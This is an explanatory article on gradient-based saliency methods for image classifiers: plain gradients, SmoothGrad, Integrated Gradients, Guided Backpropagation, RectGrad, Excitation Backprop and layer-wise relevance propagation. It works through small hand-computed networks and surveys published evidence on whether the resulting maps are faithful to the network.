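# Gradient-based saliency maps: Guided Backpropagation, Excitation Backpropagation, DeepLIFT and why their maps can be hard to interpret

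## Saliency maps and the plain gradient

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each element of an input, meant to show how much each element mattered to a neural network's output. For a photograph, the elements are pixels, and people usually view the map as an image that is brighter where the scores are larger. Researchers use these maps to check what an image classifier responds to, such as whether it recognizes a boat by the hull or by the water around it.

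The simplest saliency map comes from the gradient, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each input element. Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like static, and many methods try to fix this. Guided Backpropagation, Excitation Backpropagation and DeepLIFT are three of the best known. Each keeps the gradient's backward pass through the network but changes the signal it carries. The resulting maps often look cleaner, but they may not be faithful, meaning that they may not correctly show what the network computes. Some of these changes lose information about the class and the trained weights, so a map can look convincing while having little to do with either. Even an exact gradient can point to changes that no real input could undergo.

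### A ReLU network and its backward signal

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers, each fed by the one before. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The standard activation function in the image classifiers discussed here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is on when the input to its ReLU is positive and off otherwise. The last layer gives each class a score, called the logit, and a final step called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. As long as no unit switches on or off, each logit is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, but the weights change when a unit switches.

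By the chain rule, the derivative of a logit with respect to any input is the sum, over all paths from that input to the logit, of the product of the derivatives along each path. Backpropagation computes this for all inputs at once by sending a signal backward from the output. The signal starts as 1 at the chosen logit and 0 at the others. At a weighted sum, backpropagation multiplies the signal by the weight on each connection and adds up the results at each unit below. At a ReLU, it multiplies the signal by 1 if the unit was on and 0 if it was off. The values that reach the input are the gradient of the chosen logit.

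Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a saliency map. They began with a linear model, w·x + b, in which the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image x₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its logit by a linear function whose weights are the gradient at x₀. For a colour image, they computed this gradient in one backward pass and took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels at each pixel.

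They used the logit instead of the probability because a probability can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall. This reasoning came from a companion experiment in which they synthesized an image to maximize a class. To show that the maps locate objects, they used the brightest pixels to start a segmentation of the image and drew a box around the result. Their network was trained on image labels without any boxes, and this method gave an error of 46.4% on the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, against 29.9% for the winner. The gradient therefore carries rough information about where the object is.

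Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, had already proposed explaining a prediction by the local gradient of the class probability, for classifiers other than deep networks. In their most telling example, they trained a model on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 substructures, to predict whether a compound causes mutations, and computed the gradient for 4,512 others. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mostly positive derivatives, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones. Epoxides usually make a molecule mutagenic, but their derivatives were just below zero in steroids, which chemists already knew to be immune to this effect. An average over all compounds would have hidden that exception. However, this model was smooth and its 142 inputs were meaningful, whereas a colour photograph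 of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, hardly any of which means much by itself.

### Sensitivity and attribution

A saliency map might show sensitivity or attribution, which are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is how the output would change if an input element changed very slightly, while attribution is how much of the output that element accounts for, compared with when it is absent.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use two investments to show how an input's derivative differs from its contribution. In their example, capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an additional dollar would return more in the second. But the first investment supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000,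 and the second supplied $10,000. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses the ranking by derivative, though both rankings are correct.

The attribution in this example is gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the value of its input element. For a linear model without a bias, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the scores wᵢxᵢ add up to y, and setting element i to zero lowers y by exactly wᵢxᵢ. With a bias b, the second property still holds, but the scores add up to y − b. Both properties can fail for nonlinear models.

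Multiplying the gradient by the input can also hide pixels that matter. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, gradient times input gives the whole ball a score of zero. The product can also show sharp edges that are in the photograph but not in the gradient, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

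### A network with two pixels

A network small enough to compute by hand makes the differences between methods concrete. It has two input pixels, three hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4)
h₃ = ReLU(x₂)
y = h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃

At the input x = (2, 1), the output is y = 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The forward and backward passes go as follows.

| Unit | Sum before the ReLU | Output | Signal arriving from y | Signal after the ReLU step |
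| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| h₃ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Pixel 1 has weight 2 into h₁ and weight 1 into h₂, which is off, so the derivative of the output with respect to pixel 1 is 2·1 + 1·0 = 2. Pixel 2 has weight −1 into h₁, 1 into h₂ and 1 into h₃, so its derivative is −1·1 + 1·0 + 1·(−1) = −2. The gradient is (2, −2). A map in the style of Simonyan and colleagues shows absolute values, so the two pixels are equally bright, although increasing pixel 1 raises the output and increasing pixel 2 lowers it.

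Gradient times input is (4, −2), which sums to 2 rather than 1. The missing −1 is the bias of h₁, which is not attributed to any pixel.

We can also compare the scores with the effect of setting each pixel to zero. Setting pixel 2 to zero changes the input to (2, 0) and raises the output from 1 to 3. Pixel 2 therefore lowers the output by 2, which matches its score of −2. Setting pixel 1 to zero changes the input to (0, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to −1, a drop of 2, but gradient times input gives pixel 1 a score of 4. The two values differ because h₁ switches off once x₁ falls to 1, so lowering x₁ further has no effect, and the derivative at x₁ = 2 does not reflect this.

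No other choice of scores would fix the problem completely. Removing pixel 1 lowers the output by 2, removing pixel 2 raises it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 1, since y = 0 at (0, 0). Scores that match the two individual effects must be 2 and −2, which add up to 0 rather than 1. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that, for the methods they compared, the scores match the effect of removing every possible set of elements only if the model behaves linearly. An attribution for a nonlinear network always involves a choice about how to divide joint effects among the elements.

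### Why gradient maps of photographs look noisy

On real images, the plain gradient usually gives a scatter of bright dots that only loosely follows the object. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows this for VGG-16, an image classifier. The map for a greyhound highlights the dog and some areas around a book, while the maps for a bowl of soup and an octopus are barely readable. There are several explanations, and more than one may be true.

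Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a noisy gradient map might really be central to how the network classifies, but they favoured another explanation, that the derivative fluctuates sharply with tiny changes in the input. They took one image and moved it in small steps toward a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. If they are right, the gradient at one exact point is a poor summary of the gradients around it. Other researchers blame saturation, in which an important feature gets a small derivative because the output has levelled off. Still others attribute the noise to training, which hardly constrains the gradient outside the data manifold, the thin part of input space where realistic images lie.

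Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to refute the view that the noise in saliency maps is faithful to the network. They covered the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels, and trained a network on the result. The patch carried no information about the label, but the gradient there was nonzero. They concluded that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs and that saliency maps can be untruthful. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a nonzero derivative means that the logit changes when that pixel's value changes. The map correctly shows that the network depends on the patch, even though this dependence doesn't help with the task.

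Some of the noise comes from how networks shrink an image as it passes through. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a simple example in which a 2-by-2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16-by-16 image two pixels at a time, and the results are added up. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights, so the gradient is a regular pattern of 1s and −1s whatever the image shows. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traced a similar pattern in ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch and so sends the whole backward signal to one position. Fine-grained variation rose sharply at each max-pooling step, even in an untrained network, so training can't be the whole cause.

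Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the fine-grained part out of the gradient. The linear approximation of the network remained almost as accurate. The map's score improved from 0.18 to 0.28 on a test that adds and deletes pixels in order of their saliency scores and tracks the class probability. This gain is weaker evidence because they had chosen the filter to maximize that test score, though on other images. A second measure, which correlates the pixels' saliency scores with the effect of blanking random sets of pixels, fell from 0.40 to 0.39. They attributed this to the measure's bias toward fine-grained maps.

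Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue instead that this graininess reflects the network's own reliance on fine detail, which the sharp corner of the ReLU encourages. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how rounded that corner was. Smoother units gave smoother gradients, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet their measure of fine detail fell from 0.390 to 0.202.

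These two positions differ less than they seem to. Backpropagation computes the derivative correctly, and even the checkerboard from the sliding filter correctly shows which pixels raise the sum and which lower it. The noisy map is therefore a faithful measure of sensitivity. The disagreement is over whether sensitivity to a minute change in one pixel is worth knowing, and the filtering result suggests that much of the map's fine detail matters little to the network's overall response.

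Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Judging the maps by eye, they found that about 50 copies were enough, with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that averaging signed gradients estimates the gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the noise. In the two-pixel network, noise with a standard deviation of 1 changes the gradient from (2, −2) to about (2.1, −1.2), partly because it sometimes switches on h₂, which is off at the actual input. Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a discrepancy between the network and its smoothed version the explanation gap.

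Integrated Gradients is aimed at attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, and average the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x. The score of element i is that average derivative times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ):

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. From the baseline (0, 0) in the two-pixel network, h₁ is off for the first third of the line and on for the rest. The gradient is (0, −1) and then (2, −2), which gives scores of 8/3 and −5/3. These sum to 1, the value of y, unlike the scores from gradient times input. The scores also depend on the baseline. From (0, 1), pixel 1 scores 2 and pixel 2 scores 0, because pixel 2's value does not change along the line.

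## How Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients combine many gradients, each correct at its own point. Guided Backpropagation makes a single backward pass, modified to set every negative signal to zero at the ReLUs. On photographs, the resulting maps show sharp outlines of the object and little of its background. But much of that sharpness comes from the photograph itself, and the maps for two different classes are often hard to tell apart.

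### Three rules at a ReLU

The idea of removing negative signals comes from the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to see what units deep inside an image classifier respond to. In their convolutional classifiers, most layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of outputs called a feature map. To examine one unit, they ran an image through the network, set all other outputs in that unit's layer to zero, and sent the remaining value back to the pixels through the same filters in reverse. Since the output of a ReLU is never negative, they reasoned that a valid reconstruction of it shouldn't be negative either, so they applied a ReLU to the backward signal at each layer. They recorded the position of the largest value at each max-pooling step as a "switch" and returned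 the signal to that position.

They used the resulting pictures to diagnose problems in networks. Pictures of the first two layers of a leading classifier showed that its filters covered medium-scale detail poorly and that the large step between filter positions caused artifacts. They shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the step, and the new network classified images more accurately. They also checked some pictures by covering parts of the image with a grey square. When the square hid the region shown in a feature map's picture, that map's activity dropped sharply.

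Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that this procedure treats filters and max-pooling the same way backpropagation does and differs only at the ReLU.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) applied the deconvnet to a classifier from which they had removed max-pooling to find out whether networks need it. Without max-pooling there were no switches, and the deconvnet's pictures of higher layers lost all recognizable structure. They attributed this to high-layer units responding to many different patterns, so that no single picture can represent a unit unless the backward pass draws on a particular image. Their method, Guided Backpropagation, therefore keeps backpropagation's condition that the unit must be on and adds the deconvnet's condition that the signal must be positive.

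Guided Backpropagation was designed to block negative signals because they belong to units that lower the activation being visualized. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto similarly explain that we want to know which features a neuron detects and don't care which pixels suppress it.

Here z is the input to a ReLU and R is the signal arriving from above. In the two-pixel network with input (2, 1), the signals arriving at h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 1, 2 and −1, and h₂ is off. The three rules give the following results.

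| Method | Signal below the ReLU | At h₁, h₂, h₃ | Map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | R if z > 0, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, −1 | (2, −2) |
| Deconvnet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | 1, 2, 0 | (4, 1) |
| Guided Backpropagation | R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0 | (2, −1) |

The deconvnet gives pixel 2 a positive score, although raising pixel 2 lowers the output. It sends a signal of 2 through h₂, which contributes nothing at this input, and blocks the signal through h₃, which does contribute. Its rule doesn't use z, so it would give (4, 1) for every input. In a network with max-pooling, the switches would make the scores depend partly on the image, but this network has no max-pooling.

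Guided Backpropagation gets both signs right here. Pixel 2 lowers the output along two paths, through h₁ and through h₃, but the method drops the path through h₃, so the pixel's score is −1 instead of −2. The score is still negative because the positive signal at h₁ is multiplied by a weight of −1 on its way to pixel 2. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) says that the method allows only positive gradients. That is true of the signal leaving each ReLU, but the finished map can still contain negative scores.

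Springenberg and colleagues compared the methods by eye. To give the deconvnet its switches, they added max-pooling to their network after training. Guided Backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Guided Backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures for a network that had max-pooling from the start. These comparisons show that the pictures are sharper, but they don't test whether the highlighted pixels influenced the network's output.

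### Which function the guided map describes

For a network with one hidden layer, the guided map is an exact gradient, but of a different network. Suppose the output is y = Σ vᵢ ReLU(zᵢ), where wᵢ is the list of weights from the pixels into unit i. The signal arriving at unit i is simply vᵢ, so the guided map is

Σ max(vᵢ, 0) × 1[zᵢ > 0] × wᵢ

where 1[zᵢ > 0] is 1 if the unit is on and 0 otherwise. This is the gradient of Σ max(vᵢ, 0) ReLU(zᵢ), the same network with its negative output weights deleted. For the two-pixel network, that leaves h₁ + 2h₂.

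The deletion can remove everything that affects the output. At the input (0, 1), h₁ and h₂ are off and h₃ is on, so the output is −1 and the gradient is (0, −1). Pixel 2 alone is responsible for the output, but the guided map is (0, 0) because it describes a network without h₃.

With more hidden layers there may be no such network at all. A unit in a lower layer receives signals from several units above it, and Guided Backpropagation adds them up before checking the sign. Whether a path survives therefore depends on which other paths are active. A small example with positive x₁ and x₂ shows the consequence:

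a = ReLU(x₁), b = ReLU(x₂)
p = ReLU(a + b), q = ReLU(b − 2a)
y = p + q

When x₂ is less than 2x₁, q is off, and the gradient and the guided map are both (1, 1). When x₂ is greater than 2x₁, q is on. Unit a then receives 1 from p and −2 from q, a total of −1, and b receives 2. The gradient is (−1, 2), but the guided map is (0, 2). No continuous function has this guided map as its gradient. Such a function would have to equal x₁ + x₂ plus a constant on one side of the line x₂ = 2x₁, and 2x₂ plus a constant on the other. Along the line, these expressions grow as 3x₁ and 4x₁, so they can't stay equal.

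Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the result an "imputed version" of the gradient. A guided map of a deep network therefore does not necessarily measure the sensitivity of the logit or of any simplified substitute for it.

### Why the maps look like the photograph

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi studied the same combined rule under the name DeSaliNet and tested how much the map depends on the neuron it is meant to explain. They ran an image through AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and recorded which ReLUs were on and which positions max-pooling had selected. Then they started the backward pass from the most active neuron, from another neuron chosen at random, or from a random positive mixture of all of them. The maps barely differed, especially when the pass started from the deepest layers. They highlighted whichever foreground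 object the network had detected, even when the pass started from the neuron for another class.

The sharper guided maps didn't locate objects better than the plain gradient either. Mahendran and Vedaldi used maps from each method to start a segmentation of 4,276 photographs and measured the overlap with annotated outlines. With AlexNet, the guided maps scored 55.6%, the plain gradient 57.1% and the deconvnet 48.3%. Using the same blob for every photograph scored 46.3%. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected that the segmentation algorithm works better from a diffuse map than from one concentrated on the object's edges.

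*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains mathematically why a guided map resembles its input. The paper begins with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the logits. All the weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian with mean zero.

Consider a single patch of the image, written as a list of numbers u. Filter i has weights wᵢ, and its output at this patch enters the chosen logit with weight vᵢ. The patch's share of the guided map is

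Σ max(vᵢ, 0) × 1[wᵢ·u > 0] × wᵢ

which is a weighted sum of filters. The random filters point in all directions equally often. The condition wᵢ·u > 0 keeps only those that point to the same side as the patch. Among these, the sideways components cancel on average, but the components along u are all positive and add up. The weights max(vᵢ, 0) are never negative, so they can't undo this. With enough filters, the sum is therefore close to a positive constant times u/‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Each patch returns a copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to the image. The chosen class has dropped out entirely, because the constant is the same for every logit.

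The same argument shows why both conditions are necessary. The plain gradient keeps the right filters but multiplies them by weights vᵢ that are negative as often as positive, so the sum averages to zero and leaves noise. The deconvnet makes the weights positive but includes filters from both sides of the patch, and those filters cancel too.

The copy isn't exact, because dividing by ‖u‖ makes faint patches as strong as bright ones. To recover the image itself, Nie and colleagues had to assume that all patches have about the same length. By this argument, the resulting picture should have the structure of the photograph but not necessarily its brightness.

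It also needs many filters relative to the size of a patch. Nie and colleagues estimated that the number required grows in proportion to the number of weights in a filter. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, which have 27 weights, a few thousand at most are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes the whole photograph as input, about 150,000 numbers, and the same formula gives roughly 15 million units. The explanation therefore also depends on the local connections of convolutional networks. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters gave a recognizable guided map of a tabby cat, while a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden units gave noise. The fully connected network did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters even when it had 70,000 hidden units and the photograph was shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

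Max-pooling explains why the deconvnet had worked for Zeiler and Fergus. The unit that max-pooling selects usually has a positive output, so returning the signal only to selected units has nearly the same effect as returning it only to active ones. This makes the deconvnet behave much like Guided Backpropagation. The match is imperfect because all the units in a pooling window may be inactive, or several may be active when only one can be selected. Nie and colleagues thought this mismatch might cause the odd textures in deconvnet pictures. When they added max-pooling to their random network, the deconvnet's map changed from noise to a recognizable cat, as predicted.

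Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, showed that the weights needn't be Gaussian for the map to resemble the input, as long as they favour no direction. They tested this on VGG-16 with random weights. A non-Gaussian distribution that favours no direction gave maps about as similar to the input as Gaussian weights did. Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours some directions, gave clearly less similar maps. They also replaced the gradient's rule with the guided rule one layer at a time, starting from the top, and the maps became more similar to the input as they replaced more layers.

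### From random weights to trained ones

A trained network doesn't satisfy these assumptions, and Nie and colleagues described its guided maps as partial reconstructions of the photograph. Trained filters point in only some of the possible directions, so some patches activate no filter and disappear from the map. Filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, which removes patches of even colour, and later layers remove more. Nie and colleagues also used trained weights in the lower layers of VGG-16 and random weights above them. Background vanished as they used trained weights in more of the convolutional layers, but doing the same in the final, fully connected layers made no visible difference. The fully trained network's map resembles the output of a simple edge detector, but without the edges in the background.

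The guided map of a trained network therefore depends on training in a limited way. It shows which parts of the photograph got through the convolutional layers, which is information about the network. Zheng and colleagues interpret such maps as showing the input information that the network uses for its decision. But they also found that the maps resemble the input more closely in a random network, which has learned no decision to explain. Resemblance by itself is therefore not evidence that the network uses what the map shows.

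Nie and colleagues also argued that the map of a trained network can't depend on the class, but this part of their theory is weaker. They plotted histograms of the weights entering two randomly chosen neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The histograms were nearly the same, so they inferred that both neurons would send nearly the same picture back to the input. However, a histogram doesn't show which weight belongs to which connection, so two neurons with identical histograms can respond to entirely different patterns.

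The experiments are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, one experiment measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or the deconvnet, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. Another experiment altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed. If the guided map had shown why the network answered "panda", it should have changed along with the answer.

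The networks themselves may be part of the reason. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) found that a classifier's features distinguish less between classes in layers closer to the input. All classes share the edge and texture detectors of the lowest layers, and every signal has to pass through these to reach the pixels. That can't be the whole explanation, since the plain gradient passes through the same layers and changed much more in the tests by Nie and colleagues.

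### Class information in guided maps

Nie and colleagues concluded that guided maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, disagreed. They took photographs containing objects of several classes and computed a guided map for each class with VGG-16. Any two maps of the same photograph had almost exactly the same nonzero pixels, as the reconstruction theory predicts, but the sizes of their scores differed. For each pair, Gu and Tresp divided the difference between the two maps' average scores by the larger average and got values from 0 to 0.8. People rarely see this difference, because software usually rescales each map before displaying it.

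A difference in averages gives little information about where the evidence for a class is. If the two-pixel network had a second logit equal to 3h₁, that logit's guided map at (2, 1) would be (6, −3), three times the map for y. The averages would differ by a factor of three, but both maps would rank the pixels identically and look the same after rescaling.

In their second step, which is more relevant here, Gu and Tresp divided each map by the sum of its scores, separately for each colour channel. They then subtracted one class's map from the other's and kept the positive part. This cancels any component that differs only in overall size, so what remains must come from a difference in pattern. For a photograph of a vulture, this enhanced map highlighted the head. After a small alteration made the network classify the photograph as a kite, the map highlighted the wings. The ordinary guided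 map showed all the prominent details in both cases. To test the maps, they disturbed the pixels that each method ranked highest in altered photographs. Disturbing the pixels chosen by the enhanced maps restored more of the network's accuracy than disturbing those chosen by the other methods.

The two papers agree that the guided map, as people normally see it, is mostly a picture common to all classes. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* still describes the method as sharp but unable to discriminate between classes. The papers disagree only about whether the map also contains class information. Gu and Tresp have the better case, because Nie and colleagues found that the distance between maps was small but not zero, and their theorem proves that class information disappears completely only for random weights and a very large number of filters. But recovering that information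 takes a second map and a subtraction, and the result explains why the network preferred one class to another, not what supported a single logit.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to connect guided maps to decisions by feeding the maps back into the network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.47% accuracy, as if they were images. When a map produced nearly the same evidence for the chosen class as the original image, the network's answer was more often correct. A mismatch may therefore be a useful warning sign of an error, but the comparison can't show whether the map explains the decision or reconstructs the image, because a perfect copy of the image would get the highest possible score.

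### RectGrad

Kim and colleagues wanted a stricter rule to keep irrelevant features out of the map, since Guided Backpropagation lets through any unit that is on and receives a positive signal, however small. Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, multiplies the output a of each unit by the signal R that arrives at it, and passes the signal only if the product exceeds a threshold τ:

signal below the ReLU = R if a × R > τ, otherwise 0

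At the input, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

The product a × R estimates how much a unit contributes to the network's output. Kim and colleagues justify selecting units by this product with the function a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄, evaluated at (3, 2, 1, 0), where the four terms contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0. Selecting the largest unit output, a, would pick a₁, and selecting the largest signal, R, would pick a₄, which contributes nothing. The largest product belongs to a₂, which raises the function's value most. The largest absolute product belongs to a₃, but they reject that criterion because a₃ counts against the class.

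With τ = 0, RectGrad reduces to Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative scores removed. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so a × R is positive exactly when the unit is on and the signal is positive. The deconvnet is also a special case, obtained by adding a tiny positive number to a. This makes a positive even for units that are off, so only the sign of R matters.

In the two-pixel network at (2, 1), the products are 2, 0 and −1. Any threshold of at least 0 and below 2 passes only h₁, which gives (2, −1) at the input. Multiplying by the pixel values gives (4, −1), and removing the negative score gives (4, 0). Pixel 2 is then missing from the map, although setting it to zero would raise the output from 1 to 3. So RectGrad is even less able than Guided Backpropagation to show evidence against a class.

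Kim and colleagues set τ separately in each layer, at a chosen percentile of that layer's products. They tested this on Inception V4, a large image classifier, with photographs of cabbage butterflies. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles, the maps hardly changed and resembled ordinary guided maps, because most units are off and have a product of zero, which keeps the threshold near zero. Between the 80th and 90th, the maps showed the butterfly with some flowers or grass, and above the 95th they narrowed to the spots on its wings. Most of the paper's comparisons use the 98th percentile, which blocks all but about 2% of the units in each layer.

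They also tested whether the highlighted pixels are useful for classification. They replaced the pixels that each method ranked lowest in CIFAR-10 images with a constant value, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy fell as they replaced more pixels. RectGrad scored 0.338 on their summary measure, where lower is better, compared with 0.427 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.444 for a random ranking. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels instead, the scores were much closer, at 0.539 for RectGrad, 0.550 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.556 for a random ranking, where lower is again better. RectGrad is therefore good at identifying pixels that a classifier can do without. But because the test trains new networks, it measures which pixels are informative about the label rather than which ones the original network relied on.

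Kim and colleagues argued that the reconstruction theory doesn't apply to RectGrad, because its threshold varies from layer to layer and the product of output and signal doesn't follow the Gaussian distribution that Nie and colleagues' proof requires. They also repeated the test with slightly altered photographs and showed examples in which RectGrad's map changed along with the predicted class, though in others it hardly changed. Later work has weakened their argument. Zheng and colleagues' proof covers RectGrad without assuming Gaussian weights, and RectGrad's maps also came to resemble the input when the weights were random. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that RectGrad's maps, like guided maps, don't depend on the weights of the network's later layers.

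## How Excitation Backpropagation passes probabilities down positive connections

Excitation Backpropagation starts with a probability of 1 at the chosen class and divides it among the units below according to how much each one helped to activate the unit above. It ignores negative weights, whereas Guided Backpropagation multiplies by them and removes negative signals only when they reach a ReLU. Excitation Backpropagation's maps therefore have no negative scores and can't show evidence against the class. They also change little from one class to another, and the method's best results come from a second version that subtracts one map from another.

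### A random walk down the network

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, took the idea for Excitation Backpropagation from Selective Tuning, a model of visual attention in humans and other primates. Tsotsos, Liu and colleagues (2005) summarize the model in *Attending to visual motion*. Selection starts at the top of the visual hierarchy and moves down from coarse to fine, with a winner-take-all competition between units at each level. *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning*, which introduced the model, presents this as a way to make visual search more efficient. Choosing a fixed winner at every step produces a map that marks each location as selected or not. Zhang and colleagues wanted a graded map that could capture small differences between classes, so they replaced the fixed winner with a random draw.

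Suppose that unit j has won. The probability that unit i in the layer below wins next is

P(i | j) = aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺

where aᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and w⁺ is max(w, 0). The sum runs over all units that feed into j, so the probabilities add up to 1. If no unit makes a positive contribution, they are all zero. Several upper units can lead to the same lower unit, so its total probability, which Zhang and colleagues call the marginal winning probability, is

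P(i) = Σⱼ P(i | j) P(j)

This is the chance that a random walk from the class down to the input passes through unit i. A single backward pass computes it for every unit, one layer at a time.

The rule assumes that outputs are never negative, which ReLUs guarantee, and that each unit detects some visual feature and has a larger output when that feature is more clearly present. Under these assumptions, a unit with a negative weight can only lower the activity of the unit above, so Zhang and colleagues excluded it from the draw. Pixel values are often negative, because image classifiers usually subtract an average value from them. Zhang and colleagues therefore stopped the walk at a hidden layer, added up the probabilities at each location and enlarged the result to the size of the photograph.

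In the two-pixel network at (2, 1), neither pixel value is negative, so the walk can continue to the input. The hidden outputs are 2, 0 and 1, and their weights into y are 1, 2 and −1. Unit h₁ contributes 2, h₂ contributes 0, and h₃ is excluded because its weight is negative, so all the probability goes to h₁. Pixel 2 has a negative weight into h₁, so all the probability continues to pixel 1, and the map is (1, 0). Pixel 2 lowers the output, but it gets the same score as a pixel with no effect.

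A pixel that lowers the output can even get a positive score. At the input (3, 3), the hidden outputs are 2, 2 and 3, and y is 3. h₁ contributes 2 and h₂ contributes 4, so they receive probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. h₁ passes all of its probability to pixel 1, and h₂ divides its probability equally between the two pixels, which gives the map (2/3, 1/3). Yet setting pixel 2 to zero would raise the output from 3 to 5. The method counts pixel 2's positive effect through h₂ but ignores its larger negative effect elsewhere in the network.

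### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The same rule belongs to an older family of methods, layer-wise relevance propagation. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed dividing the output itself among the pixels. The backward signal, called relevance, starts at the value of the logit. The conservation law requires each layer to pass relevance to the layer below without changing the total.

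Their simplest rule gives each lower unit a share of the relevance proportional to its contribution aᵢwᵢⱼ to zⱼ, the sum at unit j before the activation function. The contributions can have either sign. When positive and negative ones nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the shares become enormous, so the epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

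Conservation then holds only approximately, because the constant and the biases absorb some relevance.

In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule with ε = 0 gives exactly gradient times input, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proved. The short derivation in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows why. Suppose that the relevance of each upper unit is zⱼ times the derivative of the logit with respect to zⱼ. Substituting this into the rule cancels zⱼ, which leaves

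Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (derivative with respect to zⱼ)

By the chain rule, the sum is the derivative with respect to aᵢ, so the relevance of the lower unit is its output times this derivative. A ReLU preserves this form because an active unit has the same value before and after it, and an inactive unit has an output of zero. The same argument applies to each lower layer, down to the pixels.

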